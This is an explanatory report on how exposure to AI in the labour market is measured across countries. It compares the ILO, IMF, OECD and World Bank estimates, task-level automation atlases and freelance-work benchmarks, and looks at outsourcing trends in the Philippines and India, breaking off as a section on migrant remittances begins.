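The white-collar share explains 91% of the variation in scores between countries. National income per person explains 77%, and using both raises the figure only to 93%. On average, a country whose white-collar share is ten percentage points higher scores about 0.024 higher. The white-collar shares of India and Singapore differ by about 60 points, which predicts a score difference of about 0.145, close to the actual 0.15. For most purposes, a government could learn nearly as much from its white-collar share as from its score.

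This makes the ranking of countries stable. When Murugan and colleagues replaced the ILO's scores with those of Eloundou and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.993, where 1 would mean an identical order. That supports the contrast between Singapore and Burundi, but it is weak evidence for the order of countries that both have many office jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Its occupation scores had a correlation of about 0.91 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but among non-physical tasks the correlation fell to about 0.4. Both measures rate desk work as more exposed to AI than manual work, but they agree much less about which desk work is most exposed.

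The method is also poorly suited to countries that depend on one exposed industry. The Philippines scores 0.25, well below the United States, although it is one of the countries that observers worry about most. Its outsourcing industry employs only a small part of the workforce, and the formula gives each of those workers the same weight as a farmer, regardless of the foreign currency they bring in. The formula also omits the money that migrants send home.

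Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries for which Murugan and colleagues could compare them. The median gap is 13.7% of the national score. In the Philippines women score 0.30 and men 0.22, and in Jamaica women score 0.32 and men 0.23. Differences in how many men and women hold white-collar jobs explain about half of the variation in this gap, and adding sales jobs raises that to 88%. Men are more exposed in India and Pakistan, because more of the women there work in farming and household businesses.

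The ILO's index gives a similar result for the most exposed jobs. UN News (2025) reports that 4.7% of women's jobs worldwide are in the highest-risk category, compared with 2.4% of men's, largely because more women do clerical work. The ILO expects few of these jobs to disappear entirely, but warns that partial automation could leave workers with fewer responsibilities and stagnant wages.

Murugan and colleagues began with 167 countries and dropped 26 because their statistics were unreliable, used an older list of occupations or were not detailed enough. They have no scores for China, Canada, Saudi Arabia or Malta. Without China, the comparison lacks the world's largest manufacturing workforce.

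The job groups are also broad. Murugan and colleagues use employment figures for 40 groups because few countries publish figures for all 436 occupations. Each group's score is a simple average of its occupations' scores, regardless of how many people work in each. Lawyers and musicians share a group, so a country where nearly everyone in it is a lawyer gets the same group score as one where nearly everyone is a musician. Call-centre staff are grouped with bank tellers, which hides part of the Philippines' specialism in call-centre work before the formula is applied.

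A bookkeeper in Burundi gets the same exposure score as one in Luxembourg, although *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) finds that the same occupation involves different tasks in rich and poor countries.

### Jobs that AI complements

A high score does not show whether AI would do a task in place of a worker (*substitution*) or help the worker do it (*augmentation*). The IMF tries to separate the two with a second score, which Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues proposed in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023) as an extension of the measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans.

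The second score measures *complementarity*, or how likely AI is to support workers instead of replacing them. It uses O\*NET's descriptions of work settings and required skills. *Gen-AI* (Jaumotte, 2024) gives judges and clerical workers as examples. AI could do much of the reading and writing in both jobs. But law and custom require a human to decide a court case, so AI is more likely to make judges faster than to replace them, while clerks have little such protection.

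The IMF calls an occupation highly exposed if its exposure score is above the median for all occupations, and it also uses the median to separate high from low complementarity. The jobs at greatest risk of replacement have high exposure and low complementarity. Jaumotte's figures are shares of employment.

| Country group | Highly exposed | Of which high complementarity | Of which low complementarity |
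|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

The IMF's estimate that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed comes from the same research. The gap between rich and poor countries shrinks once complementarity is included. Advanced economies have 34 percentage points more highly exposed jobs than low-income countries, but only 15 points more of the kind that AI might replace. In low-income countries, 69% of exposed jobs have low complementarity, like the clerk's, compared with 55% in advanced economies.

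*Disruption without Dividend?*, by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, draws a similar distinction. It finds that developing economies have less exposure to automation than advanced ones but about as much potential for AI to assist workers. In the IMF's figures, by contrast, rich countries have more than three times as many high-complementarity jobs. Whether poor countries can expect a share of the benefits in proportion to their risks depends on which estimate is right.

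The 40% figure is the share of the world's workers whose jobs are in the more exposed half of occupations. Because the dividing line is the median, half of all occupations count as highly exposed however capable AI is. If AI became much more capable tomorrow but the order of occupations stayed the same, the figure would still be 40%. The IMF calculated it in a staff paper of January 2024, and Georgieva was still citing it in October 2026, after nearly three years of rapid progress in AI. It is useful for comparing countries, but it cannot show whether the world's exposure is growing.

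Complementarity also has weaknesses. A government short of money might change a law that requires a human judge. Even protected jobs can become scarcer. If AI lets each judge hear twice as many cases and the number of cases stays the same, the courts need half as many judges.

Gade applied the IMF's method to about 10,000 responses to Malta's 2023 Labour Force Survey. About 60% of the workforce is highly exposed, the same as in advanced economies as a whole. About 30% work in highly exposed jobs with low complementarity, mainly as business administrators, sales workers and clerks. This group includes 41% of working women, 27% of working men, and 40% of people whose education ended with high school. Workers under 30 and those with lower incomes are also more likely to be in it.

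Gade concludes that Malta is slightly less at risk of job losses than other advanced economies because AI complements slightly more of its jobs. One passage in the paper describes the risk as possibly higher than average, which contradicts the abstract and conclusion. Either way, Malta differs from the average by only a few percentage points. The figures for smaller groups, such as young women, would be based on few responses.

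Malta's score on this measure is typical of a rich country, but Briguglio and Moncada's Economic Vulnerability Index ranks it among the most vulnerable. Both results can be right, because Gade's calculation counts an administrator the same whether her employer's customers are in Malta or abroad.

### Which sectors score highest

The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that older measures of automation pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs. Measures based on recent AI point to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

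To build their index, Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available AI models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, and gave them recent news, research and a description of each workplace. They then adjusted the results to fit data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Of the 22 broad occupational groups in the United States, only law (0.60) and business and finance (0.55) scored higher than they had in the 2023 scores. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Court reporters, who must work in real time, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The adjustment favours the occupations of Claude's users, which explains part of the high ranking of law and finance.

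The OECD's ranking is very different. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap, and so the highest exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the figures for other groups.

| Occupational group | Capability gap (smaller means more exposed) |
|---|---|
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
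| Law | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Law is at the top of Mouchel and colleagues' list and near the bottom of the OECD's, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked. Mouchel and colleagues asked whether AI could halve the time each task takes, and many legal tasks consist of reading and drafting documents. The OECD compared AI with everything a job requires, including judgement and responsibility for decisions, where AI falls further short of what a lawyer needs. In effect, the OECD combines in one number what the IMF measures with two. A law firm could fit both rankings if it kept its partners and hired fewer paralegals.

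The OECD also ranks factory work and food service much higher, partly because it counts robots and machine vision as AI, whereas scores based on chatbots treat physical tasks as out of reach. Another reason is probably that many of these jobs demand little creativity or specialised knowledge, so AI's abilities are closer to what the jobs require.

The choice of scores matters for ranking countries. Bangladesh and Cambodia, which both export clothing, get only about 0.22 with the ILO's scores. With the OECD's scores, their factories would count for much more, and a country with many factory workers might rank close to one with many office workers. Nobody has yet calculated this for every country. According to Digital Watch, the OECD lists country-level assessments among its possible next steps.

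### What the scores miss as AI improves

Economists were still using Eloundou and colleagues' scores in 2026, although those scores rate what AI could do in early 2023. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models' results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, rose by 26% over that period. It is hard to say what that increase means for a worker. The Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret because it measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even the ILO's 2025 scores predate most of that improvement.

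Exposure ratings depend a great deal on which model produces them, which complicates the obvious remedy of repeating them with a newer model. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which Yin and others put the original questions of Eloundou and colleagues to three recent models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ran a similar test for Britain with nine models. Given identical tasks and instructions, the models rated anywhere from less than 0.1% to 38% of jobs as highly exposed.

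Exposure scores also depend on the instructions given to the models. When Mouchel and colleagues gave their seven models only the task and the scoring rules, the average score was 0.465, a third higher than in 2023. When they added evidence about current AI and the workplace, and told the models to judge each task by its most time-consuming part, the average dropped to 0.311, below the 2023 figure. The choice of instructions can therefore determine whether exposure appears to have risen sharply or fallen since 2023.

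*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that a score meant for policy should rest on evidence that others can inspect, and that researchers should recheck it regularly. It rejects measuring exposure by AI use alone, because a sector may be slow to adopt a tool that already works. Mouchel and colleagues follow the same approach and designed their index so that they can publish dated versions and compare them task by task. If the same raters and instructions produce a higher score the next year, the change is more likely to come from AI.

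Even an up-to-date score would not capture some changes. A list of tasks describes a job as it is now, but employers may reorganise the job around AI, a point on which Lund and colleagues cite work by Demirer and others. If AI can do several consecutive steps, a firm can hand over all of them and combine the remaining steps into a new job. Two occupations with the same average score could therefore fare very differently, depending on whether their exposed tasks are consecutive or scattered through the day. New occupations are also missing. O\*NET has no category for the data workers who prepare and label AI training data, many of them in poorer countries.

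The most important question for countries is which abilities improve next. The invented countries D and E have the same three occupations, but half of D's workers are on farms and 60% of E's are in offices. Suppose AI software gets much better, and later robots do too.

| Stage | Farm workers' score | Shop assistants' score | Clerks' score | Country D | Country E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.435 |
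| Better software | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.380 | 0.660 |
| Better robots as well | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.785 | 0.825 |

Better software widens the gap between the two countries' scores from 0.16 to 0.28, because E has more clerks. Better robots then shrink it to 0.04. D would look relatively safe until robots improved, and then its exposure would more than double without any change in its workforce. If machines could do every task, which is the strictest definition of transformative AI, both countries would score 1.

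## Why the same job is exposed differently across countries

Giving all bookkeepers the same exposure score is reasonable only if they do much the same work everywhere. But a bookkeeper in Luxembourg probably spends the day in accounting software, while one in Burundi may write figures in a ledger and carry receipts to the bank, tasks for which a chatbot is much less useful.

Economists who apply American exposure scores to other countries seldom have an alternative. According to the ILO, only a few countries, including the United States, Germany and Italy, keep detailed, up-to-date records of what each job involves. Applying the American records to Burundi means assuming that workers there have the same computers, schooling and office routines as workers in the United States.

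### What workers report doing

One remedy is to ask workers what they do. *Workers’ Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2026) adapts the ability-based score by Felten, Raj and Seamans to answers from PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults how often they do things at work such as reading manuals, advising people or doing long stretches of physical work. It adds similar surveys from other countries and uses a statistical model to predict scores where no survey existed. The results cover 108 countries with about 89% of the world's employment.

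Workers in low-income countries score about 0.8 US standard deviations below those in high-income countries. If American workers' scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a worker from the middle of the US ranking to about the 21st percentile.

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in what people in the same occupation do. The invented countries D and E show how such differences affect a national score. With one fixed score for each job, D's national score is 0.275 and E's is 0.435. Suppose a survey finds that D's clerks mostly copy and file paper, its shop assistants keep no electronic records, and its farmers work without machines or forecasts. The clerks' score falls from 0.55 to 0.35, the shop assistants' from 0.30 to 0.20, and the farmers' from 0.15 to 0.10. D's national score is then 0.18, and the gap with E grows from 0.16 to 0.255.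 The mix of jobs accounts for 0.16 of the gap, and the different tasks account for the other 0.095, or 37%.

An earlier edition of the study, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), attributed about 47% of the variation in exposure between countries to differences within the same occupation. These differences were greatest in high-skilled occupations, so a manager's or an accountant's work varies more from country to country than a cleaner's. High-skilled jobs also account for most of a country's exposure score.

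Differences in workers' use of computers and other digital technology, and in their education and skills, explain most of the variation in a job's exposure across countries. All three are higher in rich countries. In a Polish summary of the research, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) reported that about 60% of the world's most exposed workers live in high-income countries, compared with 16.5% of the least exposed.

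Exposure also changes over time, even if AI does not. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two rounds of PIAAC and found that exposure had risen in high-income countries because tasks had changed within occupations, which a fixed score for each occupation would have missed. Changes in the mix of occupations mattered much less.

Gmyrek and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They combined PIAAC with STEP, a World Bank survey of urban workers in poorer countries, to cover 46 countries. Then they estimated how the ILO's exposure scores relate to four features of work: computer use, routine manual work, analytical problem-solving and dealing with people. Using these relationships, they recalculated each country's score from what its workers do. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

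The evidence for the poorer countries is weaker than it looks. On average, 38% of people in the STEP surveys did not answer the questions about reading at work, so Gmyrek and colleagues used answers about computers to predict the rest of each person's tasks. A finding that workers in these countries do less analytical work therefore largely reflects their lower computer use. The economists who devised the method found that its predictions correlate strongly with direct answers. But the STEP data date from 2012 to 2016, and many workers in the towns surveyed will have started using computers or smartphones since then.

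### The same task in 124 economies

Even if clerks in two countries do the same task, employers may be able to automate it in only one country. Software can check customs documents cheaply if invoices, tariff codes and shipment records are already digital, but if they are on paper, someone has to type them in first.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to measure this kind of difference. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classify the 18,797 tasks on the American O\*NET list separately for each of 124 economies, about 2.33 million classifications in all. They told the model to consider ordinary workplaces in the named country around 2026 and to ignore leading firms and pilot projects. Each task received four labels.

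| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0: no realistic automation; 1: technology helps but saves little labour; 2: it can take over a meaningful part of the task; 3: it can take over most of the task |
| Technology | Machines that do physical work; software that follows fixed rules; systems that transform information, such as translation; planning and scheduling systems; systems that predict or score |
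| Effect on workers | Mainly replaces them; mainly assists them; could do either; unclear |
| Role of AI | Whether the automation depends on models that learn from data |

Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed if it is at level 2 or 3. By this measure, the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The Atlas is useful here because the ranking by Murugan and colleagues has no score for China. But each task on the American list counts equally, however many people in China do it, so 61.6% is not the share of Chinese work that machines could do.

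The Atlas also shows that 43.2% of the tasks in low-income economies were exposed under the US label but not under the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. The label for checking land titles, for example, can change because automation is feasible where there is a formal registry with clear rules, but much less so where the job depends on knowing the local office and whom to trust.

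Local conditions also change how occupations rank by exposure. The median rank correlation between a country's ranking and the American one is 0.95 in high-income countries but 0.76 in low-income ones. Lowering every score in a poor country by the same amount would therefore not correct the error. Still, combinations of country and occupation account for only 7.3% of the variation in exposure. Most of the variation comes from some countries and some occupations being more exposed overall.

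Garg and colleagues found that, in every country, technology would replace workers in more of the exposed tasks than it would assist them in. Across all the economies, it would mainly replace workers in 37% of exposed tasks and mainly assist them in 9%. In most of the rest, it could do either, depending on how employers organise the work. Replacement makes up a larger share of exposed tasks in poorer countries but a smaller share of all tasks, because fewer tasks are exposed there. In a hypothetical example, if 10% of tasks are exposed in a poor country and technology would replace workers in half of those, it would replace them in 5% of all tasks. If 50% are exposed in a rich country and it would replace workers in a third of those, the share of all tasks is about 17%.

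The type of technology helps explain the difference. In low-income countries, software that follows fixed rules accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks, compared with about a quarter in high-income countries. Such software can run a payroll or route an insurance claim from start to finish, so it mostly automates tasks rather than helping workers do them. AI is essential to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest economies and more than 70% in the richest. Much of the automation available to poor countries is therefore decades-old office software that their firms have not yet installed.

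### How far to trust the labels

Garg and colleagues tested whether the labels stayed the same when they changed the model or the wording. They could not check whether the labels were correct, because no one has an independent record of which tasks a typical firm in South Sudan could automate.

They gave the same instructions to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. The two models agreed on whether a task was exposed 75.1% of the time, compared with about half the time by guessing. They chose the same level out of four for 48.1% of tasks and were at most one level apart for 95.0%. Rewording the instructions for the original model changed whether a task counted as exposed in 11% to 16% of cases.

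A one-level disagreement matters when it crosses the line between levels 1 and 2. If another model rated a tenth of each country's unexposed tasks as exposed, China's share would rise from 61.6% to 65.4%, while South Sudan's would almost quadruple, from 3.3% to 13%, though China would still be far ahead. The Atlas is therefore better evidence of which countries are more exposed than of their exact shares, especially at the bottom of the ranking.

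The labels for whether AI would replace or assist workers are less reliable. The two models agreed on them for 48.5% of the exposed tasks, while guessing among the three options would produce agreement on about a third. The finding that poorer countries face proportionally more substitution depends on these labels.

Garg and colleagues ran both tests without naming a country, so the tests cannot show whether the labels for particular countries are reliable. For each classification, the model received only a short task title and the country's name. Anything it used about wages, electricity or record-keeping in South Sudan had to come from its training data. The ILO cautions that scores produced by AI models reflect patterns in text more than how people work. The model may have given South Sudan low exposure partly because the country is known to be poor. However, the country-specific scores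 predict firms' use of technology better than fixed scores do, at least for broad differences between countries.

### Workers with and without the internet

Workers cannot benefit from AI without a way to use it. Gmyrek and colleagues applied the ILO's scores to 135 countries, which have 67% of the world's workers, and then looked at internet access in 49 of them.

They sorted occupations by the average score of their tasks and by how much those scores vary. If nearly all of a job's tasks score high, as in data entry, they consider automation the main risk. If the average is lower and the scores are mixed, they expect AI to help the worker, who is still needed for some of the tasks. For example, AI can track stock or analyse sales while a shop assistant serves customers.

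In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI in one of these two ways, but only 10% of the people in them have internet access, so just 1.2% of workers have exposed jobs and could use AI in practice. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, so a fixed score for the job would give the two countries almost the same exposure from it. But nearly all Polish shop assistants are online, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

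In low-income countries, less than 3% of workers have jobs that AI could automate, but these workers tend to be educated office staff with an internet connection. Among university graduates in these countries, 13.2% have such jobs, and 72% of that group are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may experience the disruption before the productivity gains.

Workers need their own internet connection to use AI, but an employer who wants to replace a clerk needs only the firm's connection. Gmyrek and colleagues measured whether people had access at home or on a personal device. Such access is an indirect sign that their offices have computers, and it does not establish whether their employers are ready to adopt AI.

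In the 49 countries, AI could assist 441.8 million jobs, but the people in 66.9 million of them (15.1%) have no internet access. This figure probably understates the digital barrier. An earlier World Bank and ILO study of Latin America and the Caribbean estimated that digital gaps hold back up to half of the jobs that AI could make more productive, about 17 million. That study measured whether people had digital technology at work, which is a stricter requirement than having an internet connection.

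### Jobs at risk and jobs that could gain

The same research supports the best-known estimates for developing countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. In a statement on the report, the World Bank (2026) put the share of jobs that AI could make more productive at 18.7% in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing ones. For every job that could be automated, about 1.3 could become more productive in high-income countries and 3.6 in developing ones.

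The 16.2% is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone in these jobs can use AI. If 15.1% of them were offline, which is the average across the 49 countries, the figure would be about 13.8%. The real reduction would be larger, because that average includes rich countries, where nearly everyone has access. Correcting for the tasks people actually do would probably lower the figure further.

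The IMF's estimates suggest almost the opposite balance for poor countries.

| Estimate | Jobs AI might replace | Jobs AI might assist |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, low-income countries | 18% | 8% |
| IMF, advanced economies | 33% | 27% |
| World Bank, low- and middle-income countries | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| World Bank, high-income countries | 14.2% | 18.7% |

The groups of countries differ, but that cannot explain a gap this large. The IMF's at-risk category includes any job with low complementarity in the more exposed half of occupations. The World Bank's figures follow Gmyrek and colleagues, whose at-risk category includes only jobs in which AI could do nearly all the tasks.

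How studies classify shop work probably explains a large part of the disagreement. Gmyrek and colleagues place it among the jobs that AI could assist, but when Gade applied the IMF's method to Malta, sales workers were one of the main groups in the category at risk. Retail and wholesale trade have the largest share of exposed jobs in low-income countries, so this choice can determine whether AI looks like a threat or an opportunity there. A trader who owns a market stall has no employer to replace her, so the more hopeful classification seems closer to the truth for her, but a supermarket cashier has more reason to worry.

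### Why the levels disagree

Estimates of total exposure vary just as much. The IMF estimates that 26% of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed, while Gmyrek and colleagues find that about 15% are exposed to generative AI. The ILO's global model gives 11%, although it uses the same occupation scores as that study. The difference presumably comes from which countries each estimate includes and how researchers filled in missing employment data.

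In the Atlas, 41.4% of classifications came out as exposed. The similarity to the IMF's estimate that 40% of the world's jobs are exposed is a coincidence, because Garg and colleagues counted tasks and gave Luxembourg the same weight as India, while the IMF counted workers. The Atlas also counts exposure to robots and ordinary software. If it counted only AI, the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries would be wider, because AI is essential to a smaller share of the exposed tasks in poor countries.

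The studies also differ in what they allow to vary between countries. With fixed scores, only the mix of jobs varies. Lewandowski and colleagues let tasks vary as well, while the Atlas keeps the tasks the same but lets the feasibility of automating them vary. Multiplying the two corrections would count the shortage of computers twice, because it partly explains both. For example, if a clerk in a poor country did only 60% of the exposed tasks that an American clerk does, and employers there could automate only half of those, multiplying would give 30%, which would be too low.

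All of these methods rank poor countries below rich ones on average. Lewandowski and colleagues, Gmyrek and colleagues, and the Atlas also all find that fixed scores overstate exposure in poor countries. A government in a low-income country can rely on these two findings, but it should not plan around any single percentage.

### Whether low exposure protects a country

For now, low exposure shields some workers. Farmers who dig and harvest by hand, for example, are unlikely to lose work to a chatbot. The World Bank reports that after ChatGPT appeared, demand for the jobs that AI could automate fell much less in low- and middle-income countries than in high-income ones.

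But part of the protection comes from a lack of computers, connections and skills, which also keeps people from using AI to earn more. At current rates of adoption, the World Bank expects the productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing countries. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption in advanced economies, rather than to their having more jobs that AI could improve.

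The protection also weakens as a country develops. If country D bought computers for its clerks and shops, its score could rise from 0.18 towards 0.275 even if AI did not improve. Its workers would become more productive, and AI could then replace more of them.

Gmyrek and colleagues worry most that countries with few office jobs today may never create them in large numbers if AI does the work cheaply. They call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to the loss of factory jobs in countries that had not yet fully industrialised. In today's rich countries, office work gave many women their first paid jobs and gave young people a way into better ones. The bypass is a forecast, and it would be hard to detect in exposure scores because a country that never hires clerks will continue to score low.

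Exposure scores can also miss gains, because they measure what AI could do within a person's job, and people also use AI as pupils, patients and customers. A farmer with one of the lowest exposure scores in the world could still benefit from AI. The World Bank describes Nuru, a phone app that works offline and diagnosed diseased crops better than agricultural advisers did. In Ghana, pupils who spent two half-hour sessions a week for eight months with Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gained nearly a full year of learning, at about five dollars per pupil.

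Access alone does not guarantee such gains. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but it helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

AI use is growing quickly in some developing countries. In a 2026 World Bank survey, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. The gap is much wider in older figures for individuals. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones.

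## Exposure through foreign demand and income

Exposure scores cover only the work people do inside a country, so they miss demand shocks from abroad. The foreign income most exposed to AI comes from office work for clients abroad, money that migrants send home, and sales of AI hardware.

### The argument that AI will undercut outsourcing

South Korea's income per person rose from $67 a year in 1953 to $33,000 by 2020. The country began with simple products that low-wage workers could make, such as textiles, and used the money and skills it gained to move into heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers calls this path a "development ladder".

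Factories now need fewer people and more expensive machines, so several governments have tried to start developing their economies through office work instead. Kenya, for example, wants to add a million outsourcing jobs in five years. People in poorer countries who work remotely for companies in rich ones earn two to four times as much as factory workers.

The threat to this plan is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system to which an employer could give the same tasks as a remote employee. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and others expect such systems by the end of the 2020s. If one cost less than a worker in Nairobi or Manila, low wages would no longer draw employers there.

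A country that lost this work would also lose a way to train its workers. People who learn to run a claims office for a foreign insurer later join local firms, start their own or teach others. This loss would be the export side of the "white-collar bypass" that worries Gmyrek and colleagues.

Returning to factories may not be an option either. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Is the Asian Economic Model Breaking?*, Chinese manufacturers had about 392 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, up from 25 in 2015, which makes it harder for Indonesia or India to compete on low wages. AI Frontiers cites experts who think Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs within 15 years.

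All this would happen only if AI does the work well enough for clients to accept it and the lower price does not bring in enough new work to keep people employed. The evidence on quality has changed quickly.

### What AI can already deliver

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects and earned more than $140,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and paid about $580. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

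In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 15.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, or about 99 projects. The next-highest scores in the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page were about 21%, for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

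Whether these success rates save clients money depends on prices. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Suppose a client always tries the AI first and hires a person for $580 if the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 15.8%, the average cost is 150 + 0.842 × 580 = $638, more than hiring the person straight away. At 41.3%, it is 150 + 0.587 × 580 = $490, a saving of about 15%. AI becomes worth trying when it succeeds on about 26% of projects (150 / 580), a rate the best model did not reach until November. The calculation assumes that Fable 5.2 needs the same budget and that checking the work costs nothing.

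Checking AI's work costs money. One project called for a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human ones, and it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. Clients will therefore need people to inspect AI's work for some time, and some of those people could be in Manila.

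Freelancers with long projects are no less exposed to AI than those with short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer.

The index is weaker evidence about outsourcing companies than about freelancers. Many of its projects are in design, animation and audio, while the largest outsourcing industries are call handling and claims processing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. A claims clerk, for example, has to notice that a form is missing and find out who has it, while a freelancer in the index starts with everything the project needs.

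### What has happened to jobs in the Philippines and India

The main reason to doubt that outsourcing will shrink is that cheaper services can attract more customers. J.C. Punongbayan's column in The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. If the number of problems stayed the same, employers would need only 87% of their staff (1 / 1.15). About 220,000 of the 1.68 million people in contact centres and business processing in the Philippines would then lose their jobs. If lower costs brought in 15% more work, employers would still need all their current staff.

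So far the work has grown. That part of the industry added about 60,000 people in 2025, and employment in Philippine outsourcing as a whole rose by 3.7%. Punongbayan cautions that firms may have cut some jobs while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without AI. Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) reports that export revenue was still rising by July, but with slower job growth.

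The industry association, IBPAP, once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) sets out two scenarios. The last column is revenue divided by workers.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
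| 2028, faster growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

According to Quiambao's *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (2026), IBPAP's president said that future growth would come from the value each worker creates. But revenue per worker is about 10% higher than in 2025 in both scenarios, which differ almost entirely in how much work foreign clients buy. AI does not do most of the work in either scenario, since revenue per worker would then rise much faster, or revenue would collapse.

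Clients might also leave for reasons other than AI. The Keep Call Centers in America Bill in the US Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator would discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. Clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, and the employment figures would look the same as if AI had replaced the workers.

India's software services exports rose by 12.8% to $203.7 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the central bank's data in Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The combined revenue of the ten largest listed IT companies grew by only 3.6% that year. One likely explanation is that multinationals have opened their own offices in India. If a foreign bank moves its software work from an Indian supplier to its own office in Bangalore, the supplier loses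 revenue but India's exports stay the same. Slow growth at the largest Indian IT companies is therefore poor evidence that AI is reducing India's exports.

Nasscom, the industry's lobby group, expected employment in India's whole technology industry to rise by 2.3% to 5.95 million that year and revenue to grow by 6.1%, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. In February 2026 it expected exports of $246 billion, a rise of 5.6%, as Business Standard reported, but the newspaper's November article gives Nasscom's figure as $264.4 billion, a rise of 13%. The later growth rate is closer to the central bank's.

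Forecasts for India are worse than its recent results. The bank Nomura expects lower prices caused by AI to cut Indian IT companies' revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027, though the pressure may begin to ease within two or three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The ratings company Crisil expects little growth in revenue or staff this year or next, as Sangeetha G reported in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

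Nasscom itself now describes a "reset" of 12 to 18 months. Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026) summarises a report in which Nasscom predicts less routine work in call centres and software maintenance, but new customers among smaller businesses that could not previously afford custom software. Because Nasscom is a lobby group with reason to sound optimistic, its prediction about call centres is more credible than its prediction about small businesses.

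The statistics also lag behind the technology. The Philippine employment figures are for 2025, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could complete one project in 40. India's figures run to March 2026. If a model that completes two projects in five changes what clients buy, the change will not appear in annual figures before 2027. The growth so far is good evidence against predictions that chatbots alone would wipe out the industry, but it is little evidence of how the models of late 2026 will affect it.

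### Money that migrants send home

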